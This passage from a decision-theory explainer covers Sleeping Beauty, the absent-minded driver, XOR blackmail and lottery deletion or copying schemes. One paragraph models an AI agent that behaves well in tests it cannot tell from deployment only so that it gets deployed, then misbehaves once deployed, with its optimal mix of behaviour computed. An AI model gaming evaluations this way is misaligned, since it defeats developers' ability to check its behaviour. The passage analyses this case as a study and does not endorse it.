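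| What she values | No Wednesday | Wednesday worth 10 | Wednesday worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of awakenings | 12 | 22 | 17 |
| Average per awakening | 6 | 7.33 | 5.67 |

Both measures favour an extra awakening worth 10. They disagree about one worth 5, as they did about the program's second copy.

The recommendations of the four rules of choice depend on whether "not run" refers to the whole experiment or to each awakening. If it refers to the whole experiment, Beauty runs in every case, so the fixed-value and conditional-average rules both reduce to maximising her utility. The difference rule subtracts the value of a world in which nobody ever woke her, which is the same whatever she picks. Even under the no-ranking rule, the options are comparable. All four rules then recommend an extra 10, and whether they recommend an extra 5 depends on whether her utility is a sum or an average.

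If the condition applies to each awakening separately, the rules give different answers. The fixed-value rule gives a missing awakening the value k, so Beauty wants to be woken on Wednesday if that awakening is worth more than k. Under the conditional-average rule, she wants it if it is worth more than 6. Under the difference rule, she wants it if it is worth more than the world would gain from letting her sleep through Wednesday. The no-ranking rule does not rank waking on Wednesday against sleeping through it.

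Averages are harder to apply when a coin toss decides the number of awakenings, because there are two ways to take them. Suppose heads brings one awakening worth 10 and tails brings two worth 2 each, and the researchers could add an awakening worth 7 after heads. A halfer averages within each world first, so the addition lowers her expected value per awakening from 6 to 5.25. A thirder pools all the awakenings, so it raises hers from 4.67 to 5.25. If Beauty maximises the average, she would therefore refuse the addition as a halfer and want it as a thirder. The expected sum rises from 7 to 10.5 and does not depend on her credences.

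On Sunday she can ask for the schedule she prefers. Getting that schedule is harder once the experiment has begun, because the drug will erase any resolution she makes. Suppose the room has a button at every awakening, and the researchers wake her on Wednesday, for an awakening worth 10, if and only if she presses it on Tuesday. If she cares about the sum, she should press according to both CDT and EDT, since today may be Tuesday and pressing on another day does no harm.

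If she cares only about her current awakening, CDT gives her no reason to press, because a later awakening cannot improve this one. EDT does give her a reason, because pressing now is evidence that she presses every time, in which case there are three awakenings and two of them are worth 10. The expected value of her current awakening is then 7.33 instead of 6. But if Wednesday's room has no button, she knows when she sees one that today is Monday or Tuesday. The expected value is then 6 whether or not she presses, so EDT no longer gives her a reason to press.

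Another difficulty arises if each press subtracts 3 from Beauty's payoff and she cares about the sum. Pressing every time then gives 22 − 9 = 13, and never pressing gives 12. If a CDT thirder expects to press every time, she gives Tuesday a probability of 1/3. Pressing on Tuesday brings an awakening worth 10, less the 3 she will lose by pressing again on Wednesday. The expected value of pressing is therefore 7/3 − 3, which is negative, so she should not press. If she expects never to press, Tuesday has probability 1/2 and pressing is worth 5 − 3 = 2, so she should press. Neither expectation is stable. Pressing with probability 2/3 is stable and is also the best plan, worth about 13.3. Conitzer's guarantee for thirders does not cover this game, because Beauty's action changes how often she wakes.

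The researchers might instead decide whether to wake Beauty on Wednesday by predicting on Sunday whether she will press. If pressing has a downside, a causal reasoner who cares about the sum does not press, because the researchers have already made their prediction. If they predict accurately, they don't wake her a third time. An evidential reasoner who can't tell which day it is presses as long as the value of the extra awakening outweighs the downside of pressing three times. If she wakes and a calendar shows that it is Wednesday, she already knows she got the extra awakening, so only an updateless Beauty still presses.

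## The absent-minded driver: when a plan decides how often it is consulted

The absent-minded driver's own plan determines how often he has to decide, whereas in the usual Sleeping Beauty problem a coin determines how often Beauty wakes. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) introduced the case. A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all of this before he sets out.

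The driver always reaches the first junction, but he reaches the second only if he continues at the first. His policy therefore sets the chance that it is invoked a second time. This influence is causal and involves no caller or predictor, so it is real under both CDT and EDT when he is at the bar, though the two theories diverge once he is on the road.

### The best plan at the bar

Because the driver can't tell the junctions apart, his plan must give the same instruction at both. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. He can do better by randomising. Suppose he continues with probability p each time he reaches a junction. He then ends up in the disastrous area with probability 1 − p, at home with probability p(1 − p) and at the motel with probability p². The expected value of the plan is

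4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a fair coin at each junction is worth 5/4. The best plan is p = 2/3, where the slope 4 − 6p is zero, and it is worth 4/3.

The driver needs to toss a coin at each junction, because if he tossed it once in the bar and followed the result all the way, he would always get either 0 or 1. Following earlier work by J. R. Isbell, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising at each decision can beat every definite plan only if the agent may face the same decision twice on one path without noticing.

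### Second thoughts at a junction

Suppose first that the driver has no coin and has sensibly planned to continue. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now has an expected value of 1/2 · 0 + 1/2 · 4 = 2, and continuing to the motel is worth only 1, so he wants to exit. But if he is disposed to exit, he can't have passed a junction already, so this must be the first one and he should continue, which brings him back to where the argument began.

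The coin does not remove the difficulty. A driver who follows the plan p = 2/3 on many trips reaches the second junction two thirds as often as the first. When he finds himself at a junction, the probability that it is the first is therefore 1/(1 + p) = 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein let him reconsider the whole plan with this belief, choosing a new probability q of continuing now and at any later junction. If he is at the first junction, q is worth 4q − 3q². If he is at the second, it is worth 4 − 3q. The expected value is

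3/5 · (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 · (4 − 3q),

which is highest at q = 1/3. The new plan appears to be worth 9/5, against 8/5 for the old one. Yet a driver who used q = 1/3 on every trip would average only 1, less than the 4/3 he would have got by leaving the plan alone. His preferences have not changed, and he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction.

If he adopted 1/3 as his plan and reviewed it in the same way, he would assign probability 3/4 to being at the first junction and revise the plan again, to 1/2. The only plan he would not revise is p = 4/9, which is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, when evaluated at the bar.

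### Aumann, Hart and Perry's reply

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that planning in the bar differs from acting on the road, but deny that the two conflict. In their view, Piccione and Rubinstein give the driver a power he lacks. At one junction he can decide only what to do there. He also knows that whatever reasoning he follows here, he follows at the other junction too. The right test is therefore to hold his behaviour at the other junction fixed at the planned 2/3 and ask whether he could gain by acting differently at this one:

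- Exiting now is worth 3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 8/5.
- Continuing now is worth 3/5 · (1/3 · 4 + 2/3 · 1) + 2/5 · 1 = 8/5.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. If he expected to continue at the other junction with a probability above 2/3, he would prefer to exit here, and if he expected a lower one, he would prefer to continue, so only p = 2/3 passes the test. The best advance plan always passes it, as it did for Beauty.

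Indifference is weak support, however. Schwarz (2008), in a draft of *The Absentminded Driver*, points out that a driver who is certain he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction has no reason to prefer 2/3 here to any other probability. The driver should expect to be just as indifferent at the other junction, so it is unclear what justifies his certainty about what he does there.

The reply also works only if the driver has a coin. Without one, a driver who expects to continue at the other junction should exit at this one, and a driver who expects to exit there should continue here, so neither definite choice is stable. Aumann and colleagues consider this version not particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) object in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their response to the critics, that rationality concerns choice from whatever options an agent has, and that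 these may not include a randomising device. CDT leaves a driver who has no coin undecided. Schwarz has interpreted such indecision as a distinctive psychological state in which a chance process below the level of deliberation selects the act. Under EDT, the driver should continue, because a driver who exits wherever he can gets 0.

Whether the driver controls his later behaviour also depends on how he is built. In a variant from Piccione and Rubinstein, a program computes his probability of continuing at each junction. He can accept its output or replace the program with one that continues with some fixed probability from then on, which lets him determine what happens at the next junction. Suppose the output is 2/3, the replacement uses 1/3, and he believes that he accepted the output at any earlier junction. Replacing the program is then worth 9/5 and accepting its output is worth 8/5,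 as in the original paradox. The only output he would not want to replace is 4/9.

The result depends on what the driver believes about earlier junctions. A driver who is disposed to replace the program does so at the first junction and never faces the choice again. If he knows this about himself, facing the choice tells him that he is at the first junction, where keeping 2/3 is worth 4/3 and switching to 1/3 is worth 1. He should then accept the output after all. But a driver who is disposed to accept it could be at either junction, so he again has a reason to switch.

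Other replies also recover 2/3, each by changing what the driver believes or controls. Joseph Halpern lets him reconsider only at the first junction, where his problem is the same as in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver who finds no reason to change his plan should rule out being at the second junction. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), Gilboa argues for modelling such problems so that no agent can face the same decision twice on one path. He replaces the driver with two agents who share the driver's payoffs, either of whom may come first. If both use the same strategy, the equilibrium is again 2/3. But in another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. This is worth 2, because half the time the agent who exits comes second and gets home. No plan available to the original driver is worth that much, so the two-agent game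 is not quite the same problem.

Piccione and Rubinstein reach no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, although they call committing to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

### Beliefs and decision theories in combination

The reply from Aumann and colleagues combines CDT with thirder beliefs. An evidential reasoner, who expects to choose the same q at both junctions, can't hold the other one fixed. His belief about where he is must then change with q, whereas in the original paradox it stayed at 3/5. For an EDT thirder, the expected value becomes

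[(4q − 3q²) + q(4 − 3q)] / (1 + q) = (8q − 6q²) / (1 + q).

This expected payoff is highest at q ≈ 0.53, because trips that reach the second junction count twice, as the tails awakenings did for Beauty. An EDT halfer counts each complete trip once, weighted by its probability, and so gets back to 4q − 3q² and the original plan. Schwarz concluded in his draft that halfers face no paradox.

A halfer who follows CDT still departs from the plan of continuing with probability p = 2/3. Under that plan, he believes he is at the first junction with probability 1 − p/2 = 2/3, so exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 2/3 · 2 + 1/3 · 1 = 5/3. The two options are equally good only if he expects to continue with probability 0.74.

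| Driver | Probability of continuing | Value at the bar |
|---|---|---|
| CDT thirder | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| CDT halfer | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT thirder | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| EDT halfer | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The pairings that keep to the best plan are the same ones that protected Beauty from sure losses. The EDT halfer strictly prefers that plan, 2/3, while the CDT thirder is merely indifferent. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, argues that all four combinations lead to interestingly different solutions.

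The driver's valuation of the trip is also puzzling, even if the plan never changes. In the bar, he values the plan at 4/3, but at a junction, a thirder values it at 8/5. Adam Grove and Halpern observe that he would now refuse an offer of 4/3 to abandon the trip, although he would have thought it fair in the bar. Halfer beliefs remove the gap. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) show that such shifts do not depend on having a decision to make. Their car exits at each junction with probability 1/2, whatever the passenger thinks, yet the passenger's probabilities can still change without new information. A higher valuation on the road is therefore not in itself a reason to revise the plan.

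### How hard it is to find the best plan

The driver's problem has one unknown, p, and can be solved with a line of calculus. Larger problems with imperfect recall, in which an agent forgets something it once knew, can be much harder. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that finding the best advance plan is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. This holds even if the agent has only one state of information and no path contains more than three moves. With perfect recall, a single agent's best plan can be found in polynomial time.

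An equilibrium for a CDT thirder, meaning a plan that passes Aumann and colleagues' test, is easier to find in principle. For a range of problems that includes the driver's, Tewolde and colleagues show that finding an approximate equilibrium is in a complexity class called CLS. Problems in this class always have a solution that can be reached by local improvements, but the path may be very long, and no fast general method is known. Deciding whether any equilibrium reaches a given value is again NP-hard, both for CDT thirders and for EDT halfers. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to games with several players.

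*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how algorithms perform on 61 such problems, some with millions of decision points. A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan finished on only 28% of them. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the plan in the direction of steepest improvement, converged on 72%. A version of regret matching, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far, converged on 90%. In the listed cases where the best value is known, these local methods reached it. However, the paper also gives an example in which both kinds of local method settle on a plan that is arbitrarily worse than the best one.

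One family of these test problems has the same structure as the driver's problem. A developer tests an agent in simulation and deploys it only if it behaves well there, and the agent can't tell a test from deployment. In one example, misbehaving in deployment is worth 10 to the agent, behaving well there is worth 1, and failing a test is worth 0. The number of tests in the example is random, but suppose there is exactly one. If the agent behaves well with probability p, it expects 10p − 9p², which is the driver's formula with a payoff of 10 in place of 4. Its best plan is to behave well with probability 5/9. With n tests the formula becomes pⁿ(10 − 9p), and the best p rises to 20/27 for two tests and to 1 for nine or more. The agent gains nothing from the tests themselves, but it behaves well in them because the same policy determines whether it is deployed.

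### A driver who cares only about the second junction

This variant is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the driver's preferences apply only if he reaches the second junction. If he does, he would rather get home than go to the motel. He has no preferences about trips that end at the first exit.

He reaches the second junction with probability p. Once there, he exits with probability 1 − p and continues with probability p, so the average value of the trips he cares about is 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. If a trip that ends at the first exit has the constant value k, the fixed-value rule gives

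F(p) = p(4 − 3p) + (1 − p)k.

With k = 0 this is the original problem, and the best plan is again p = 2/3. For k between −2 and 4, the best plan is p = (4 − k)/6, so if k is 1, the driver should continue half the time. He should always continue if k is −2 or less, and never continue if k is 4 or more, because he can't get more than 4 by going on to the second junction.

The conditional-average rule ignores k and maximises 4 − 3p. This improves steadily as p falls, although the driver reaches the second junction less and less often:

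| p | Chance of reaching the second junction | Conditional average | Advance value with k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 67% | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 1/3 | 33% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3.70 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 3.97 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 |

As p approaches 0, the conditional average approaches 4 and the advance value falls to 0. At p = 0 the driver never reaches the second junction, so there is nothing to average. For any positive p, a smaller p does better under the rule, so the rule has no best policy. Setting a minimum for p would make the rule usable, but the driver would always choose the minimum.

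This happens because he can't tell the junctions apart. If he could, he would exit at the second junction, and the conditional average would be 4 however often he continued at the first. The rule would then favor neither reaching the second junction nor missing it, as one might expect of a preference that presupposes reaching it. Since he can't, he can exit more reliably at the second junction only by exiting more often at the first, and the rule includes the benefit but leaves out the additional trips that end at the first junction.

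Deciding at a junction does not help a driver who follows this rule. Every trip that counts passes through both junctions, so halfers and thirders agree about those trips, and under EDT both still prefer a smaller p. A causal reasoner who expects to continue with positive probability at the other junction prefers to exit now, because exiting at the first junction means the trip doesn't count and exiting at the second takes him home.

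The remaining two rules help the driver little. The difference rule subtracts the same amount for every p, so he still needs a value for trips that end at the first exit. Every change in p changes the chance of reaching the second junction, so the no-ranking rule never ranks one plan above another, even though he prefers home to the motel.

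## The blackmail letter: when a policy decides which messages arrive

A policy can determine which messages an agent receives, just as the absent-minded driver's plan determines how often he has to choose. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a letter asking for it. The predictor sends the letter if and only if either there are no termites and she would pay, or there are termites and she would refuse. The letter explains this arrangement, and after reading it she has to decide whether to pay.

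The case is called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects in *Termite dilemma* that this isn't blackmail in the usual sense. In his version, the sender writes in the letter that they did not put the termites there.

### Two policies before the letter

Suppose that the chance of termites is 1% and that the predictor is never wrong.

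| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Refusing lowers the expected loss by $990. The formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus* includes the $1,000 payment even when no letter comes, which would make a payer's expected loss $11,000, but refusing is still better.

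The chance of termites is 1% under both policies, but the policy changes when the letter arrives. A payer receives it in 99% of cases and a refuser in 1%. If a payer owned a hundred such houses and one was infested, she would receive 99 letters, one for each house without termites, and pay $99,000.

The difference is much larger in an earlier version from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). The reader is an AI system that trades shares, and the sender is a researcher who has its source code. There is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the trader $150 million, and the researcher asks for $100 million. A trader that refuses expects to lose $0.6 million, and one that pays expects to lose $100.2 million.

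### After she has read the letter

Under EDT, the homeowner should pay. Given that the letter has come, paying means she has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing means she has them and loses $1,000,000. The sender could ask for $999,999 and she would still pay. Her expected loss before any letter arrives would then be about $1,000,000, compared with $10,000 for someone who refuses.

In the caller example, evidential reasoning no longer favoured balking once the program had read its input. The program cared about which input it had been called on, and it learned this by reading B, so its later choice gave it no further evidence about that.

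The homeowner cares about whether she has termites. The letter leaves that open, but it links the termites to her choice. Before it arrives, the two are independent, and the chance of termites is 1% whether she is a payer or a refuser. But the predictor sends the letter only for certain combinations of the two, so they are perfectly correlated among people who have received it. Reading the letter therefore creates a correlation, whereas reading B destroyed the one that the program had relied on.

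This is why EDT can select the homeowner's inputs here. The predictor forecasts what she would do after reading the letter, which is when EDT tells her to pay. Her willingness to pay therefore brings her letters in 99% of cases.

It also makes her act against her own earlier preference. If she learned of the scheme before the predictor had made a forecast, EDT would favour refusing, and she would spend up to $990 on a device that prevented her from paying. Without such a device, she pays when the letter comes.

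EDT favours paying even when the predictor is imperfect, as long as its accuracy is above about 51.3%. Suppose it forecasts her choice correctly nine times out of ten, whether or not there are termites, and sends letters according to the forecast. Once she has a letter, the probability of termites is about 0.1% if she pays and 8.3% if she refuses, so she expects to lose about $2,100 by paying and $83,300 by refusing.

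Under CDT, she refuses to pay, because whether the house has termites is already settled and refusing saves $1,000 either way. She also refuses under updateless choice, which compares the policies as they stood before the letter arrived. The expected loss is $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing. These figures are the same whether policies are evaluated by their effects or by the evidence they give, because neither policy makes termites more or less likely.

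Levinstein and Soares use the case to support their own theory, functional decision theory (FDT). MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) describes an agent that picks whichever output of its decision algorithm works out best overall, given that every other copy of the algorithm will output the same. Such an agent treats the predictor's forecast, but not the termites, as depending on this output, so it refuses to pay. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that the theory still lacks a full account of what would be true if an algorithm had a different output from its actual one.

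### Managing the news

David Lewis argued in 1981 that following EDT amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news", and that by its standards an ostrich with its head in the sand is rational. As Gallow explains the complaint in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, EDT can favour an act because it is a good sign, even if another act would leave things better. When the homeowner pays, she gets very good news about her house, but paying leaves her $1,000 poorer.

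Older examples involve a hidden common cause, like the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. In *An odd decision theory*, Pruss (2025) imagines a gene that leads to a horrible death and also makes people very likely to choose one flavour of ice cream. Under EDT, everyone should choose the other flavour, however much less they like it, although the choice doesn't affect who has the gene.

Ellery Eells's answer to such examples is called the tickle defence. A gene can affect a deliberate choice only through the chooser's beliefs and desires, and she can notice their influence, the "tickle", before she acts. If she notices a craving for the suspect flavour, the craving is already evidence that she has the gene. Among people with the same craving, those who eat the ice cream are no more likely to have the gene than those who don't, so EDT permits her to eat it. The defence assumes that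 she can detect whatever is influencing her. Some evidentialists may also object to its implications, because Eells used it to argue that EDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

*Smoking Lesion Steelman* raises another difficulty for examples of this kind. In the standard version, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, so people with the lesion are assumed to smoke more. But if they all follow EDT, none of them will smoke, and the correlation that was supposed to deter them disappears.

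Neither answer helps with the letter. Soares and Fallenstein say that Eells's defence does not apply to their version. The termites don't influence the homeowner's desires, so there is no craving for her to notice. The correlation comes from the predictor's rule for sending letters, and it holds among people who follow EDT as well as everyone else.

The defence would work again if the predictor read only an inclination that she could notice in herself and sometimes act against. If she noticed an inclination to pay, the letter would mean she had no termites, so she could keep her money. If she noticed an inclination to refuse, the letter would mean she had termites whatever she did, so paying would be useless. She would refuse either way. But the predictor in the story correctly predicts the act itself, however she arrives at it.

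### A case without a predictor

Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) offers a case against EDT that needs no predictor. Kidnappers holding a man called John have tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he learns the result, he is shown a coloured light in each of two rounds. After heads, the light is green with probability 90% and red with probability 10%, and after tails these probabilities are reversed. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light to show red in any later round. His captors erase his memory of each decision, and he is certain that he always makes the same decision when he sees red. He now sees a red light.

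If John doesn't pay, the probability that he faces torture is 90%. If he pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he rigged it in the first round. Red is then weaker evidence of tails, and the probability of torture falls to about 86.7%. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, as long as he cares enough about avoiding torture. Yet the coin lands tails half the time whatever he does, and paying whenever he sees red costs him $1.09 on average. Under both CDT and FDT, he should not pay.

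The homeowner gets more letters because someone else predicts her policy, while John causes the extra red lights himself. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to a migraine sufferer who can pay a forecasting company to send her false alarms as well as true ones. Each alarm would then be less worrying, but she would have just as many migraines. EDT would not recommend buying the false alarms. Under EDT, however, learning that she had already bought them would be good news, and John is paying for the same kind of news, since paying now gives him evidence that he also paid in an earlier round.

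The figures depend on one's view of self-locating belief. Some halfers hold that John learns from a red light only that he sees red at least once. On that view, the probability of torture is 0.495/0.59, or about 84%, whether or not he pays, so he keeps his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore add a second coin that makes the light bright in one round and dim in the other, so that no two of his experiences match. All the main views then give 90% and 86.7%. John must still treat his choice under a dim light as evidence of his choice under a bright one, much as the agent in Conitzer's Dutch book must do for rooms of different colours.

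EDT can also recommend paying to avoid information for a better reason. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent knows that it would take both boxes if it saw the contents, and that the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. So the agent pays the $1 to stay ignorant. Isaacs and Levinstein find this less troubling than John's case, because the agent is paying to prevent itself from later making a choice it already regards as a mistake. John has no later decision to make, except whether to pay another dollar.

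### How evidentialists reply

Richard Jeffrey saw no real difference between preferring something as an act and preferring it as news because, as Gallow quotes him, "you make the news". On this view, "managing the news" is just a hostile description of deliberation. Someone who cooks a good dinner also creates good news about dinner. This reply works when the act causes what the news reports, but the homeowner's payment doesn't remove termites.

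Arif Ahmed defends EDT in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), arguing that people make better decisions by considering what their choices reveal instead of what they cause. Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed distinguishes several senses in which a theory might favour the ostrich. In some senses every standard theory does, and in others not even EDT does. His preferred definition concerns direct manipulation of one's own beliefs, such as taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT does not recommend the pill, because it evaluates acts by the agent's current beliefs, and by those beliefs a world in which she has taken it is no better. For the same reason, it doesn't recommend leaving a medical result unopened. Isaacs and Levinstein accept all this, but reply that John's payment is foolish whatever one calls it.

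The usual argument for EDT is that people who follow it leave Newcomb's problem richer. But in John's case they are tortured just as often as everyone else and have less money, and in the termite case they lose $990 more on average. The homeowner could answer that we should compare only people who have received the letter, among whom payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000. But defenders of CDT argue similarly in Newcomb's problem that we should compare only people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, among whom those who take both boxes do better. An evidentialist who rejects that comparison cannot easily rely on this one.

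One could instead add to EDT the requirement that an act must still look best supposing one will choose it. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that this would plausibly stop John from paying, but they are sceptical of the requirement because in some problems no act meets it.

The most effective reply is to choose a policy without updating on the evidence. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* treats XOR blackmail as having been the main effective argument for CDT over EDT, but points out that an updateless version of EDT also refuses to pay. For anyone who already has reasons to choose by policy, then, this case is no reason to prefer CDT. Giving this reply means conceding that EDT goes wrong when it is applied act by act. It also means setting aside evidence that can be very strong, since the homeowner who refuses to pay knows, as she does so, that her house is infested.

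*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that a predictor who acts on what someone would do in a situation that may never arise is another player in a game. Critics of choosing by policy judge the branch in which it turns out badly, while its defenders judge the policy as a whole. The predictor in the letter case fits the description of a player well. It collects an average of $990 from each payer and nothing from refusers, so a greedy predictor has no reason to bother with people known to refuse. Refusing is also easier to defend at the moment of choice than balking on B was, because the program that balked gave up a certain gain of 2, whereas the homeowner saves $1,000 by refusing. CDT also recommends refusing.

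### A reader who cares only about worlds with the letter

Choosing by policy protects the homeowner because she cares about her house whether or not a letter comes. Suppose instead that the reader is an agent whose preferences apply only if it reads the letter. In worlds where it reads the letter, it would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. It has no preferences about other worlds, including those where termites are eating the house and no letter has come.

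Under the conditional-average rule, this agent pays. If its policy is to pay, it reads the letter only when there are no termites, and its average loss is $1,000. If its policy is to refuse, it reads the letter only when there are termites, and its average loss is $1,000,000. The EDT homeowner paid because of the same figures, but they applied to her only after she had read the letter, whereas they apply to this agent before it reads anything. Updateless choice protected the homeowner because it had her choose without conditioning on the letter. It doesn't protect this agent, because the condition is part of the agent's preferences and so leads it to pay no matter how early it chooses its policy.

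CDT also recommends paying if the agent chooses its policy before the predictor makes its forecast, because a policy of paying then causes the letter to arrive when the house has no termites. A CDT agent that decides after reading the letter refuses, since the termites are already there or not and refusing saves $1,000. The predictor foresees this, so the agent gets the letter only when its house is infested, and it does far worse by its own measure than if it had bound itself to pay.

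The other rules' results depend on how they treat worlds without a letter. In the table, utility is in dollars, a sound house with nothing paid has utility 0, and k is the fixed utility of a world without a letter.

| Rule | Pay | Refuse | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-value | −990 + 0.01k | −10,000 + 0.99k | paying if k is below about 9,194 |
| Conditional-average | −1,000 | −1,000,000 | paying |
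| Difference | −990 | 0 | refusing |
| No-ranking | none | none | neither |

Under the fixed-value rule with k = 0, the agent pays, because the rule gives an infested house without a letter the same value as a sound one. The agent would refuse only if k were above about 9,194, which would make missing the letter worth more to it than a sound house and $9,000 in cash. Under the difference rule, the termite loss cancels out and only the payments remain, because the house would have termites 1% of the time even if nobody had switched the agent on. The no-ranking rule can't compare the policies, because one leads the agent to read the letter in 99% of worlds and the other in 1%.

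Judged by the conditional average, the agent makes no mistake by paying. Its policy leaves just as many houses infested as refusing would, but they are all in worlds it doesn't care about. A homeowner who let such an agent answer her post would still have to pay for those repairs, and would lose $990 more on average than if it refused.

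## The lottery: deletion after a loss, copying after a win

The agent that read the letter needed a predictor to keep the bad outcomes in worlds it didn't care about. A program can do this without a predictor if it can control how many copies of it run after each outcome of a random event. Suppose it holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. To the program, a run after the draw is worth 10 if the ticket has won and 2 if it has lost. Before the draw, the program can install a script that deletes it after a loss, or one that copies it many times after a win, but neither script affects the draw.

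### Deletion after a loss

Suppose the program's preferences apply only if it runs after the draw. Without the deletion script, it always runs, and the expected value is 10 · 0.000001 + 2 · 0.999999 = 2.000008. With the script, it runs only after a win, so the conditional average is 10. The script is therefore better under the conditional-average rule.

If a million programs with independent tickets all install the script, one of them wins on average. The script deletes the losers, so every program that runs after the draw is a winner. The script raises the probability that a program has won, given that it runs after the draw, from one in a million to 1, without changing the probability of winning.

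The other three rules treat deletion as they treated balking in the caller example. The fixed-value rule favours the script only if not running is worth more than 2, and the difference rule favours it only if, after a loss, the world would do better without the program. The no-ranking rule gives no verdict.

CDT and EDT agree here, since the script causes the deletion. But the script has to act automatically. A program that has already seen its ticket lose can't improve the average of its later runs by deleting itself, because it would have no later runs.

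The script must also be extremely reliable. If it fails once in a thousand losses, survivors of a failed deletion outnumber winners by about a thousand to one, and the conditional average is only about 2.008. For winners to make up half the total, the failure rate has to be as low as the chance of winning.

### Survival in many-worlds physics

Philosophers have debated a similar way of reasoning about death. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of reality. Branches have different weights, which take the place of ordinary probabilities. In his 2001 lecture "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?", David Lewis argued that nobody should expect the experience of being dead "because there is no such experience" (quoted in *Expecting Immortality*, 2007). According to a University of Manchester summary of the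 lecture, he concluded that the cat should ignore the branches on which it dies, calculate its expectations from the rest, and be confident of surviving. *Expecting Immortality* suggests that one can instead have a negative expectation, which means not expecting any further experiences.

Peter J. Lewis had made a similar argument in 2000. He imagined being invited to spend an hour in the box with Schrödinger's cat, with a 50% chance of death by poison and some risk of a lesser punishment for refusing. If only surviving successors count, one should get in. In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, Papineau replies that one should weigh good and bad outcomes on all branches, whether or not one has a successor there to experience them. After the hour, the survivor can rightly assign probability 1 to having survived. But rescaling the probabilities this way before getting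 in, when half the weight still lies on branches where one dies, is a mistake Papineau calls "premature renormalization".

Papineau also argues that if a future is valuable for its experiences, a future without them is worse. For the program, this means setting the value of not running below 2, so that the fixed-value rule rejects deletion. But the program's conditional preferences don't include that comparison, so Papineau's argument doesn't show that the program has misjudged its preferences.

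O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, defends the survival-conditional view, which leaves branches without a survivor out of the calculation instead of giving them a utility of zero. He compares this to asking what sort of home a person could give a child if she had one. Her income on branches without a child is irrelevant to that question. O'Brien applies the view only to value that comes from personal experience, so a person could still count her family's grief on branches where she dies. He thinks the dispute is about which question it is rational to care about, and that proofs about rational choice in many-worlds physics don't settle it.

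O'Brien thinks the argument depends on many-worlds physics, which guarantees that someone survives on some branch. In a single world, the program will almost certainly never run again after installing the script. But the conditional average is 10 in both cases, so an agent that follows the rule would gamble whichever physics is true.

Computer scientists call conditioning on a chosen outcome, such as survival, postselection. A program could guess the answer to a hard logic puzzle at random and have a script delete the program unless the guess passes a check. Any run that survives holds a correct answer, however unlikely the guess was, but someone outside who needed the answer would usually find only a deleted program. In *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* (2005), Scott Aaronson proved that a quantum computer with postselection could efficiently solve exactly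 the problems in a class called PP. The class includes every problem whose solutions are easy to check, as well as problems such as deciding whether most candidate solutions are correct.

### A billion copies after a win

Copying leaves the losing run in place and adds more winning runs. Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009) gives a procedure for a conscious program that holds a ticket in a quantum lottery:

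1. The program suspends itself just before the draw.
2. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies and wakes them for ten seconds, long enough to see the result.
3. The computer suspends the copies, merges them into one program and restarts it.
4. If the ticket loses, the program simply wakes up.

Yudkowsky's ticket has odds of a billion to one. With a one-in-a-million ticket and a billion copies, the proportions are the same. Among a million programs that follow the procedure, one wins on average and produces a billion winning runs, while the others produce 999,999 losing runs. The share of winners is

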